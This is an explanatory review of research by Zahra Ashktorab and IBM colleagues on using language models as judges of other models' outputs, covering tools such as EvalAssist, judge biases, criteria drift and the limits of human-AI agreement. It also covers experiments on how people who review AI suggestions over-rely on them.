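# What Zahra Ashktorab's research implies for trustworthy evaluation of generative AI

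## Who Zahra Ashktorab is and how language models judge other models' outputs

Zahra Ashktorab studies human-computer interaction, or how people use computing systems and how the design of those systems changes what people do. She works at IBM Research, and *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) lists her at its laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. She received her doctorate from the University of Maryland in 2017 with a thesis on tools against cyberbullying, and her earlier papers at IBM include work on chatbots and on games that a person and an AI play together. According to dblp's bibliography, *Zahra Ashktorab*, she and her colleagues began publishing experiments on AI-assisted data labelling in 2021. In this kind of labelling, a model proposes a label for a piece of text and a person accepts or changes it. In 2024 much the same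 group turned to LLM-as-a-judge, the use of a large language model to grade or compare a language model's outputs. Nearly all of this is team work with changing lead authors. Michael Desmond led the group's first paper on a judging tool, Qian Pan led the one on design recommendations, and Ashktorab led several of the later studies. The move from labelling to judging also changed the person's job, because someone who uses a judge has to write down what a good answer is as well as check the model's verdicts.

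### Why teams use judges

Evaluating model outputs is hard partly because there are so many of them. A developer choosing among three models and five prompts for summarising support calls has to compare fifteen summaries of each call.

A public benchmark is a fixed set of questions, often with known answers, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU. Developers can look up how each model scored instead of testing the models themselves. In *EvalAssist*, a paper about their judging tool of the same name, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) agree that these scores help in picking a model, but consider them insufficient for a specific use, for data particular to that use, or for creative tasks.

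*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the method, illustrates the gap with an example. Two small models got a multiple-choice question about what happens to the money supply when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Both answered correctly that it rises. The follow-up task was to explain how this affects daily life, with three examples. One model gave the same point about the money supply three times, slightly reworded. The other, a version of the same model with further training on conversations, explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs. A multiple-choice benchmark covers only the first question, which both models answered correctly.

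Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that an output shares with a reference answer, but an open question has no single right wording to compare against. Benchmarks and automated metrics also often miss qualities such as politeness, tone and inclusiveness, according to *LLM as a Judge Without the Headaches*, the AI Alliance's announcement of EvalAssist as open-source software.

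The remaining option is human grading, which researchers still treat as the standard for every other method, but it is slow and expensive. Werner Geyer, a colleague of Ashktorab's at IBM, said in a 2025 article by the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab that benchmarks "aren't use case-specific" and that human evaluation "doesn't really scale". A language model judge seems to avoid both problems, because it takes its criteria in plain language, needs no reference answer and can grade thousands of outputs.

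None of this helps if the verdicts are unrelated to people's judgments of the same texts. The usual test is human-AI agreement, the share of cases in which a person and the judging model give the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still compare a model's agreement with humans to humans' agreement with each other, and a recent study shows that this comparison needs careful interpretation. In *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI system for questions about environmental justice around data centres, four researchers working in pairs labelled 185 claims as supported or unsupported by the evidence. GPT-4o matched their labels 90.0% of the time and the newer GPT-6-Astra 85.1%, while the humans agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. By that measure,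 GPT-4o meets the human standard and GPT-6-Astra falls slightly short.

But GPT-4o flagged only 3.8% of the claims as unsupported, compared with 9.5% in the human labels and 13.5% for GPT-6-Astra. A judge that approved every claim would have matched 335 of the 370 human labels, or 90.5%, more than either model did. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of a good judge when nearly all the claims deserve the same verdict. The study reports both judges' scores and treats neither as definitive, which seems right.

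### One judgment, step by step

*EvalAssist* (Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same tool, describes how a judge model makes a single judgment. For example, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues asked a judge model to grade four summaries of a news article about an auction where a dress Vivien Leigh wore in *Gone with the Wind* sold for $137,000.

The user first supplies the outputs (here, the four summaries) and any context the judge needs (here, the article). The outputs can come from any model or from a person, since the tool does not produce them.

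The next part is the criterion, the written standard that the judge applies. For example, the criterion might be whether the summary is clear and coherent, with "yes" and "no" as the possible ratings and a line explaining what each means. Users can also write scales with more ratings.

The software inserts the context, one output and the criterion into a ready-made prompt, which instructs the model to assess the output briefly against that criterion and leave out any general assessment. The model replies in free text. Desmond and colleagues loosely based this approach on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before giving an answer.

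EvalAssist uses the model's own probabilities to determine the verdict, because a model asked directly for a rating sometimes gives one that is not on the list, or replies in a format that the software cannot read. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software computes how probable the model makes each permitted rating as a continuation of the prompt and the assessment, and records the most probable rating as the verdict. If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" has 0.6, the verdict is "no", and the gap between the two numbers roughly indicates the model's certainty. This method takes more computation than asking for the rating directly. It also requires access to the probabilities, and if the model's provider does not give it, the tool can fall back on the written reply.

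The explanation that the user sees beside the verdict is the model's summary of its own assessment, written in response to a separate prompt. Because the model wrote that assessment before the verdict, the summary does not explain how the probabilities were produced. The verdict prompt includes an instruction to check the answer against the assessment, so the two should usually agree, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

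The user expected a "yes" for the second of the four summaries of the auction story and a "no" for the other three. The judge returned "no" for all four, so it agreed with the user on three. According to its explanation, the second summary copied the article's first two paragraphs when it should have condensed them. The user may have overlooked a real fault, or a faithful copy of the opening may have been good enough for the user's purpose, in which case the criterion should explicitly allow copying. The judge cannot settle that question, because the answer depends on what the user wants the summaries for.

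### Direct assessment and pairwise comparison

The procedure just described is direct assessment, in which the judge grades one output at a time against a criterion. Many current evaluations use it, often with a simpler setup. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, the judge receives a question and a response and returns a label ("aligned" or "misaligned") and a rating from 1 to 9. It grades each response separately, without access to human labels or its own earlier verdicts.

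In pairwise comparison, the judge decides which of two outputs better meets a criterion. The steps stay the same, except that the criterion needs no list of ratings, because the judge can only choose the first output or the second. With more than two outputs, EvalAssist compares every possible pair and ranks each output by its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won.

Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues also put the same four summaries through this procedure. The second summary, which had failed under direct assessment, won all three of its pairwise comparisons. The fourth won two, the first won one and the third won none, which was the order the user expected. The judge's explanation under direct assessment was that the second summary lacked accuracy, clarity and coherence, but its explanations in the comparisons rated the same text as more accurate and clearer than the others.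 These explanations don't strictly contradict each other, since a weak summary can still be the best of four. But a ranking produces a winner even when every output is poor, so a developer can't learn from a win rate whether any of the outputs is fit to use.

In return, pairwise comparison is more sensitive. Zheng and colleagues point out that a judge grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between them, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparative results when the judge model changes. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues add, citing earlier research, that choosing between two texts is easier than rating one, for both people and models.

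Pairwise comparison can require many more judgments than direct assessment. Directly assessing *N* outputs takes *N* judgments, while comparing every pair takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2. For 20 outputs, that is 20 judgments against 190. To check whether order affects the result, the developer can also run each pair in reverse order, which doubles the 190 judgments to 380. For direct assessment, the software reverses the list of ratings instead, which doubles the 20 judgments to 40.

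| Outputs | Direct assessment | Direct, both orders | Pairwise comparison | Pairwise, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 190 | 380 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 4,950 | 9,900 |

The difference hardly matters with four outputs, but with a hundred, pairwise comparison takes almost fifty times as much computation, and each judgment may itself take several calls to the model. An ordinary judgment in EvalAssist uses three prompts, so the 380 judgments for 20 outputs take 1,140 calls if every run repeats all three. Partly to limit computation, the tool has users settle their criterion on a small sample before they apply it to a whole dataset.

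### Three biases

Positional bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt. Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer outputs even when they are no better. Self-enhancement bias is a tendency to favour outputs the judge itself produced.

Positional bias is the easiest of these to test for because a developer can change only the order of the outputs. The judge compares A with B, then B with A. If a different output wins the second time, the order affected the result. Zheng and colleagues count such a pair as a tie, while EvalAssist flags it in red and leaves the decision to the user. In *EvalAssist*, a workshop paper on the tool, Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025) treat the check as a measure of uncertainty. This is sensible, since one would expect the order to affect the result when two outputs are nearly equal in quality.

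A verdict that stays the same when the order of the texts is swapped may still be wrong. A judge that always prefers the longer text, for example, will choose the same winner in both orders, so the swap won't reveal this bias.

The effects of length and authorship are also harder to isolate. Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias by taking answers that contained lists and adding rephrased copies of those lists, which made the answers longer without adding information. To test for self-enhancement bias, they would have had to rewrite one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality. They saw no easy way to do that and had limited data, so they left open whether the bias existed in the models they studied. A developer can reduce the risk of this bias by choosing a judge that did not write any of the outputs, and EvalAssist offers several judge models partly for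 this reason. *UDHRBench* instead deliberately uses judges from the same family of models that generated the responses, so that the researchers can evaluate the models in both roles.

### Ashktorab's public position

In 2025 Ashktorab explained her view of judges to a wider audience in an article and a video. The article comes from the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, which funded a project she leads with Geyer and two University of Notre Dame researchers. In her team's user studies, people's criteria for evaluating model outputs depended on the context and changed as they saw more outputs, a change researchers call criteria drift. She told the lab that people make many assumptions about evaluation, and she rejects the assumption that it is "easy to define, static, and remains consistent over time". She also said that people find it hard to evaluate models even without AI help, which she sees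 as a reason to build better tools.

Ashktorab's video *LLM as a Judge* (2025) is a six-minute introduction for IBM Technology's YouTube channel. She recommends LLM judges to anyone tired of grading by hand because they can handle large volumes, let the user revise a criterion along the way, and assess qualities that word-overlap metrics cannot, such as whether a text sounds natural. She then goes through the three biases and concludes that they do not make the whole approach worthless, but that users must stay alert to them. She suggests swapping positions as one way to catch bias (transcript in Learning Library, *LLMs as Judges*).

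Both pieces come from organisations with an interest in the work, and neither is a good source of detailed evidence. The article presents changing criteria as a difficulty that evaluators tend to overlook. The video presents them as a reason to use model judges, because a user whose standards have changed can edit the criterion and run the judge again. Both points are valid, within limits. Regrading 20 outputs by direct assessment takes only 20 more judgments, but if people labelled those outputs under the old criterion to check the judge, someone has to relabel them by hand.

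## Studies of how practitioners write and revise evaluation criteria

Someone who edits a criterion and reruns the judge has to decide when the criterion is good enough. Practitioners wanted from the start to use human-AI agreement as the signal, stopping once the judge's verdicts matched their own, but later studies give reasons to be careful with this approach.

### What users of the first tool asked for

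Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight data scientists and engineers at a large technology company while they tried EvaluLLM, the prototype that came before EvalAssist. The paper calls them domain experts, but their domain was model evaluation. All eight had the same task of finding the best model for writing news headlines.

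A user of EvaluLLM wrote a prompt, chose some models and used an empty text box to describe what makes a good headline. The judge then compared the models' headlines in pairs. To check the judge, the user could pick the best headlines without seeing which model wrote each one, and the tool calculated how often the user and the judge agreed.

Some participants had trouble writing criteria in an empty box. One called it "too simple" and wanted templates to edit. Another struggled because he had to define his criterion before he could see any headlines. Participants also wanted a separate score for each quality, since a single win rate hides trade-offs, and they wanted to read the exact prompt the judge received. One noticed that the same model always seemed to come first and asked whether the tool switched positions.

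A data scientist in the group pointed out that it is hard to phrase a criterion clearly enough for a model, and also hard to decide "what it means for a title to be good". Templates help mainly with the phrasing.

The same data scientist planned to revise his judge until it reached "a decent annotator agreement and then let it go wild". Another participant wanted the tool to signal when to stop revising. Pan and colleagues recommend nearly the same workflow, and EvalAssist later adopted it. The workflow works only if agreement on the small sample used for editing carries over to the rest of the data.

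### The EvalAssist experiment

Ashktorab and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 15 IBM employees who had evaluated models before. Each person did three tasks twice, once by direct assessment and once by pairwise comparison. They wrote criteria for judging whether a summary of a news article was good, how inclusive an email about an office Christmas party was, and whether an HR chatbot's answers were faithful to a company document. Because of this within-subject design, differences between people cannot explain a difference between the methods. Participants revised each criterion until satisfied and then filled in a short survey with five-point scales.

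The 15 participants did six tasks each and ran 131 evaluations in all, or about 1.5 per task. They ran 0.72 more evaluations per task with direct assessment than with pairwise comparison, or roughly 1.8 against 1.1. So in pairwise comparison, people usually wrote a criterion, ran it once and stopped.

| Measure | Direct assessment against pairwise comparison | Differences between the three tasks |
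|---|---|---|
| Evaluations run | More with direct assessment: F(1,14) = 12.64, p = 0.003 | Not reported |
| Human-AI agreement | Not reported | Marginal: F(2,28) = 2.73, p = 0.08 |
| Trust in the judge | Not significant | Not significant |
| Helpfulness of the positional bias flag | Not significant | Not significant |
| Helpfulness of explanations | Higher with direct assessment: F(1,14) = 7.79, p = 0.014 | Not significant: F(2,28) = 0.09, p = 0.92 |
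| Workload | Not significant: F(1,14) = 3.02, p = 0.10 | Significant: F(2,28) = 9.41, p = 0.0008 |

The researchers suggest that people ran more evaluations with direct assessment because it gave them a greater sense of control. Another possible reason is that direct assessment gives people more to fix, because they have to define the ratings as well as the question.

The paper's conclusion states that agreement was stronger with direct assessment, but this claim is unreliable because the results section contains no test of that difference. The only difference reported there is between tasks, mainly between the emails and the chatbot answers, and it is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

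Participants rated explanations 0.73 points more helpful with direct assessment than with pairwise comparison. The layout may explain this, since EvalAssist showed direct assessment explanations beside each verdict, while users had to click to see the pairwise ones and then read through several. Trust did not differ significantly between the two methods. One participant who trusted the judge less complained that it "was opinionated on the way to evaluate and didn't enforce my criteria".

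Positional bias appeared in 35% of the evaluations. Participants rated the positional bias flag as more helpful when it appeared than when it did not (t(28) = 2.98, p = 0.003). This result is unsurprising, and the test treats the ratings as independent although they all came from the same 15 people. One participant took the flag as a cue to simplify and rephrase the criterion.

Summarisation was 0.78 points more demanding than the chatbot task. The two methods did not differ significantly in workload, but this is weak evidence that they are equally demanding, because a modest difference could easily go undetected with only 15 participants. Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison, and four said that it depended on the task or that they would combine the two.

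### How the criteria changed

With direct assessment, 37% of the changes made a definition more specific and 18% switched to a different judge model. One of the simpler revisions, to a criterion for summaries, looked like this:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "The summary should be accurate and concise" | The same sentence, followed by "Has no fake data generated outside of reference" |

The new sentence describes a fault that a judge can look for, and it would apply to any article. Other criteria were much narrower. One was whether the summary described the dress worn by Vivien Leigh "with details of price and date", which would not apply to other articles.

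In the email task, one participant's first criterion asked the email to mention different cultures and holidays. The participant later added that it should use terms such as "holiday" and "festive". One of the emails printed in the paper already contains both words. The participant may have had a general principle in mind or borrowed the words from a good example, and the final criterion would look the same either way.

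People also disagreed about what "inclusive" meant. Some thought an inclusive email had to mention every holiday. Others wanted it to mention no particular culture, and one participant checked whether the gifts stayed within a $40 limit. An email that lists Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali would pass under the first definition but fail under the second. Two developers with these opposite criteria could each reach perfect agreement with their own judge, so an outsider can learn very little from a high agreement score without reading the criterion.

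### Criteria drift and the trouble with agreement

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They studied people using EvalGen, a tool that has users grade some outputs and then selects automated graders that match those grades. They found that people need criteria in order to grade, but grading also helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, which is a problem for any method that fixes the criteria in advance.

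Drift is often good. A user may form a view on copied text only after seeing a summary that copies the article's opening. But drift also makes a rise in agreement hard to interpret.

The judge agreed with the user on three of the four summaries of the auction story. The user could make the screen show full agreement in any of three ways. The user could state that copying is acceptable, which would improve the criterion if that is true for the user's purpose. The user could also require a summary to name both Vivien Leigh and Heritage Auctions, as only the second one does, but that would fit the criterion to one example and fail on other articles. Or the user could leave the criterion alone and change the expected verdict on the second summary from "yes" to "no".

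Ashktorab and colleagues saw all three kinds of behaviour. Some participants changed their expected verdicts partway through a task, especially after reading the judge's explanations, though the paper does not report how many. Switching the judge model can also produce agreement. One participant kept the same question throughout the chatbot task but changed the model, the number of ratings and their definitions, so it was unclear which change had helped.

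Teams can also drop the requirements that a model handles badly. For *MultEval*, a study of how groups write criteria together, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who had evaluated language models in teams. One described developers who "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". Agreement on the remaining criteria may be excellent, but those criteria leave out part of what the experts wanted.

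### More test cases did not raise agreement

Testing a criterion on outputs that the user graded beforehand and did not use while editing can reveal whether the criterion fits only a few examples. Do, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) collected the data for such a check in *Generate, Evaluate, Iterate*, although they mainly studied whether synthetic test cases help people write criteria.

The 24 participants, all from one technology company, first graded 20 short texts for bias and 20 for politeness. Each then wrote one criterion with a tool that generates test cases and another without it. Users of the tool choose a subject area, a persona such as "opinion columnist", a length and the number of cases for each rating, including borderline cases. Without the tool, participants could write their own cases or take them from ten real examples, and 13 used the examples.

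Twenty of the 24 participants preferred the tool. Participants used an average of 9.1 test cases with it and 5.2 without it (p < 0.001), and their reported workload did not differ significantly. Six people without the tool tied their criterion to a particular example or subject, compared with one who had it. That suggests variety in test cases discourages overfitting, though the numbers are small and the researchers did not test the difference.

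The criteria themselves agreed with their authors about equally well in both conditions:

| Texts used to measure agreement | With the tool | Without the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own test cases | 0.85 | 0.89 | p = 0.44 |
| Texts that the participant had graded beforehand | 0.57 | 0.59 | p = 0.50 |

The larger gap is between the rows, with agreement falling by about 0.3 when the judge moved from the cases people used while editing to the texts they had graded earlier. Random guessing would match half of the labels on the bias task and a third on the politeness task. Yet participants gave their criteria median satisfaction ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5.

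Do and colleagues do not test this gap, and overfitting is only one possible cause. The participants' own cases may have been easier. Their standards may also have drifted during the session, making their earlier labels out of date. Asking people to regrade the original texts at the end, without showing them the judge's verdicts, would help separate these explanations. If the new labels matched the judge much better than the old ones, drift would be the more likely cause.

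Another weakness of the study is that the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the synthetic cases and judged them. Practitioners whom the researchers interviewed before building the tool had worried about this kind of circular testing.

### Breaking a criterion into assertions

*MetricMate*, a 2025 workshop paper by Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, presents a tool meant to make evaluation criteria easier to inspect. The tool splits each criterion into small assertions that pass or fail, as engineers do with large software tests. "Friendliness", for example, might become one assertion about greetings and another about tone. The user sees examples that pass and fail each assertion, and can reword the assertion or correct the judge's verdict.

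Before finishing the design, the researchers watched six people, four software professionals and two doctoral students, write criteria for a chatbot that interviews hospital patients. Each reviewed 50 patient messages with the chatbot's replies. They could easily pick out bad replies but struggled to explain what was wrong with them. They also disagreed with one another. For example, one participant didn't want the bot to say it was sorry that the patient felt unwell, while two others counted such remarks as empathy.

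Assertions would show where that disagreement lies, though they would not settle it. Two people who disagree about whether a reply is "friendly" might find that they disagree only about small talk. The workshop paper does not test whether the finished tool produces better criteria, so the case for assertions rests on this design study and on the analogy with software.

MetricMate adds the user's corrected verdicts to the judge's prompt as examples. This may well improve the judge, but a developer who then included those cases when measuring agreement would be testing the judge on answers it had already been given.

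### When the human verdict is wrong

All of these measures use the person's verdict as the standard, but people make mistakes. One participant in the EvalAssist experiment wrote that the judge "was more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric" and had exposed gaps in a quick assessment.

The same problem has occurred in SWE-bench Verified, a more formal evaluation that uses automated tests to grade solutions to programming tasks. OpenAI audited some of those tests and reported in February 2026 that many rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

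On this view, a user who changes a verdict after reading the judge's explanation may have corrected an error, and low agreement may reflect the person's mistakes. This is a good objection when something other than the person's opinion can settle the question. If a chatbot tells an employee that they can upgrade a flight with a corporate card, someone can check the travel policy. In such cases, the human label is only evidence about the right answer, and a careful judge's verdict may be better evidence.

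It works much less well for tone. No document can show whether a hospital's chatbot should express sympathy before it asks about symptoms. The hospital has to decide, and the criterion states its decision. A judge's output can show that someone misread a reply or applied their own standard inconsistently, but not that they were wrong to want sympathy.

Many everyday criteria mix facts that anyone can check with preferences. A "good summary", for example, has to be accurate to the article and the length its readers want. These parts are worth separating, as MetricMate does, because evaluators who disagree about accuracy should recheck the article, while a disagreement about length should be decided by the people who will use the summary.

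### What an outsider could check

These studies are small. Fifteen people are enough to show that practitioners can read one word in opposite ways and that some change their verdicts to match the judge, but too few to show how often this happens elsewhere. The participants were mostly technical, and those in the EvalAssist experiment all worked for the company that built the tool. EvalAssist had over 700 users inside IBM by 2025, according to the workshop paper by Ashktorab and colleagues, but that does not show that the criteria those users wrote were good.

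The main exception is a team of four teaching specialists whom Chiang and colleagues observed in a 90-minute session. The team wrote criteria for a chatbot that advises instructors and were unsure how to phrase them for a judge. One member suspected that small changes of wording made no difference to the verdicts, but the team had no time to check.

Their tool, MultEval, keeps every version of a criterion and records who wrote each one, along with any examples attached to a proposed change. It also uses a model to label the reasons people disagree, such as different goals or different readings of a word. Those labels deserve little weight so far. When two researchers independently classified 40 proposed changes, their agreement ranged from −0.09 to 0.48 across five categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the labels the researchers later settled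 on ranged from 0.23 to 0.61. A sentence from the person who made the change, explaining the disagreement, would be more useful.

EvalAssist lets users export and share a finished criterion, so a colleague can run the same test on new data. To check how the developer arrived at that criterion, an outsider would also need the earlier versions, the judge model and prompt behind each run, the outputs in each test, and the developer's verdicts from before they saw the judge's. The outsider could then recalculate agreement against the original verdicts and see how much of the improvement came from the developer changing their mind. They could also check the criterion for details copied from the test cases, and run the final version on outputs that weren't used in editing it.

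## Experiments on over-reliance by people who review AI output

Organisations often have a person check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. This adds safety only if the reviewer catches the AI's errors. Reviewers can fail through over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong suggestion, or under-reliance, which is rejecting a correct one.

Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors corrects 30. If the reviewer also overturns 4% of the 950 correct verdicts, that adds 38 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 58. In general, review reduces errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the judge's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of correct verdicts the reviewer overturns. Human-AI agreement does not measure *c*, because a reviewer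 who approves everything agrees with the judge every time but catches no errors.

### Writing HR answers with an unreliable assistant

The group's most detailed evidence on over-reliance comes from people who wrote text with AI help. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) studied people producing training data for a chatbot that answers employees' HR questions. "Content-grounded" means that each answer has to come from a particular document. Having a model draft the answers and a person correct them is cheaper than having two people write a whole conversation, but any mistake the person misses goes into the training data.

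The participants were 34 employees of the researchers' company, and just under a quarter worked in HR. Each did eight tasks, which gave 272 answers. In each task, they saw an HR document averaging about 555 words, a conversation that ended with an employee's question, and a suggested reply. Participants were told in the instructions that the AI might be wrong and that they should check the document.

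The suggestions came from Flan-T5-XXL, a 2022 model far weaker than those of 2026, and from a version of it trained further for this kind of dialogue. Four of the eight suggestions were accurate, and the other four were hallucinations, which here means replies that sounded relevant but had no support in the document.

The researchers also tested three cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think before they see or accept an AI's suggestion. An earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had found that such features reduced over-reliance in decision tasks, although participants gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings. Each participant in the HR study got one of the three, and it appeared in half of their tasks:

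- Formulate: the participant wrote an answer before seeing the AI's.
- Read First: the participant saw the document before the rest of the task.
- Highlight: the software coloured the sentences in the document that most resembled the AI's reply.

Highlight is only loosely a forcing function, because it directs attention but doesn't make anyone stop. Several participants complained that it marked the wrong passage.

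To measure quality, three of the researchers wrote a reference answer for each task. Four of the researchers then compared each participant's answer with the reference, without knowing which condition the participant was in, using six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. A seventh question asked whether the participant seemed to have used the AI's suggestion.

| Measure | Accurate suggestion | Hallucinated suggestion |
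|---|---|---|
| Mean quality score (six questions) | 5.77 | 4.34 |
| Answers that used the suggestion | 91.6% | 13.3% |

Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). Participants were fairly good at spotting hallucinations. They used about 18 of the 136 they saw, and 22 of the 34 participants never used one.

That makes the fall in quality harder to explain. If those 18 answers had all scored zero and the rest had matched the 5.77 average, the mean would have dropped only to about 5.0. Most of the fall must therefore come from participants who had rejected the hallucination. One likely reason is that they had to write the answer themselves. Another is that the questions were harder. One question that came with a hallucination asked how many days of maternity leave an employee gets, and the reference answer was to admit not knowing and refer her to her manager. The hallucinations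 always came with the same four questions and the accurate suggestions with the other four, so the design cannot separate the effect of a bad suggestion from the effect of a difficult question.

The forcing functions did not significantly affect quality (p = 0.079 for whether one was present) or how often people used hallucinated suggestions (p = 0.117). The paper's list of contributions nevertheless states that they improved overall quality, which the test does not support. The results also don't show that forcing functions fail, because people used a hallucination only 18 times across all combinations of three features that were each present or absent, far too few to detect anything but a huge effect.

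Ashktorab and colleagues also suggest that forcing functions can backfire. In the tasks without a forcing function, people in the Formulate group used the AI's suggestion 61% of the time, against 42% in the Highlight group. The researchers think that people who had found it tiring to write their own answers relied on the AI when they no longer had to. One participant wrote, "It's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch". This explanation is plausible, but the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.09), though the researchers treat it as significant in parts of the paper.

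### How people combined their own answers with the AI's

In a decision task, a person either accepts or rejects the AI's suggestion, but a writer can also edit it. Participants who used a hallucination sometimes copied it exactly, sometimes changed or removed a few words, and sometimes added material from the document.

In the strangest pattern, participants kept the AI's wrong answer and added the right one. In a task about booking a hotel for a personal trip, the AI replied that the employee could of course use the corporate credit card. One participant copied this and then added that employees can book personal travel with their own credit card. An employee who read that answer would not know which card to use. According to the paper's abstract, users did this "often", but it gives no count, and the count cannot exceed the small total of about 18.

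One participant in the Formulate condition first answered a question about benefits after retirement by saying they did not have the information. After seeing the AI's hallucinated reply, they submitted an answer telling the employee to sign up with the new employer because benefits might otherwise be reduced. Writing an answer first did not protect this participant from the suggestion, but it left a record of the change that would not exist if the suggestion had appeared at the start.

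This participant never pressed the copy button. Neither did the participants who wrote 45 of the 142 answers that used a suggestion, so a system that logged only copying would have missed the AI's influence on almost a third of these answers.

The researchers also sorted participants by how they relied on the AI. The 12 people who had used at least one hallucination scored lower over all eight tasks (about 34 to 36 points, against about 43 for the others). This is partly true by definition, since using false text lowers the score. The labels for under-reliance are a bigger problem because they contradict the paper's own figures. The paper puts 19 people in groups that supposedly never used an accurate suggestion, which means at least 76 accurate suggestions went unused. But it also reports that participants used 91.6% of accurate suggestions, which leaves only about 11 unused. The paper's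 finding that under-reliance did little damage therefore deserves no weight.

### Earlier experiments on labelling

The group had already studied AI assistance in simpler tasks. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) had 54 people choose labels from a large set, with or without an assistant that predicted the most probable ones. The assistance made labellers faster and more accurate, especially when the correct label was among those the assistant showed. A short list saves reading, but someone who works from it may never consider a label that the assistant left out.

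In the same year, Ashktorab and colleagues published *AI-Assisted Human Labeling*, a study of batching, in which a person labels a group of similar items with a single decision. Batching saves effort when the items belong together, but when they do not, one careless decision produces several wrong labels. Over-reliance then causes more errors than it would with single items.

Brachman, Ashktorab and colleagues (2022), in *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution*, extended the idea to items on which labellers disagreed. Companies usually settle such conflicts by majority vote. The researchers wanted an AI to help find cases where the majority was wrong, and let 144 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, settle whole groups of conflicts at once.

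Automation increased the workers' accuracy per unit of time, but that measure can rise even when accuracy falls. Someone who gets 80% right in five minutes scores higher than someone who gets 90% right in ten. Workers used the automation about equally often whether it applied the labellers' choice or the AI's. Showing both choices "may reduce inappropriate reliance", which is a sensible claim because a visible disagreement gives the worker a reason to look at the item.

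### People who check an AI's verdicts

None of these participants audited a judge, but those in a Google DeepMind experiment came much closer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI rater from Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web and decided whether sentences from a chatbot were accurate. It was in effect a judge with a single criterion. They then recruited people online to rate the same sentences and showed different groups different parts of the AI's work.

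The comparison below covers the 280 sentences on which the AI rater was least confident. It rated 60.5% of them correctly. The paper does not state the 45%, but it follows from the other numbers.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
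| Evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Showing them only quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, people with AI help were less accurate than the AI rater alone, so having them review every verdict would have added errors overall.

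In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at the task, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them significantly less accurate than no help.

When a task has no single right answer, showing people a model's suggestions can distort the evaluation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave crowdworkers a language model's suggested labels for subjective tasks. The workers were no faster, but they felt more confident, and they adopted so many suggestions that the overall distribution of labels changed. When the researchers used those labels to score a language model, its measured performance rose significantly. A developer who looks at the AI judge's verdicts before writing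 down their own would inflate human-AI agreement in the same way. Some EvalAssist users changed their expected verdicts after reading the judge's explanations.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment on checking AI suggestions. People who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, perhaps because approving an item was the quickest way to finish it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation.

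These experiments show that a suggestion influences the person checking it, and that financial incentives are a poor remedy. Incentives had no consistent effect in *Bias in the Loop*, and Jain and colleagues found that a bonus as large as the hourly wage did not reduce over-reliance.

The studies differ on how much damage a bad suggestion does. The HR writers rejected almost 87% of the hallucinations, but they had a short document to check, half of the suggestions they saw were wrong, and the AI gave no reasons for its replies. The people rating sentences had to search the open web, and they read an argument for each wrong verdict.

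### How much of this applies to judges

Seeing a suggestion first influenced people in writing, subjective labelling and fact-checking, with models of very different quality. It probably also influences people who audit AI judges.

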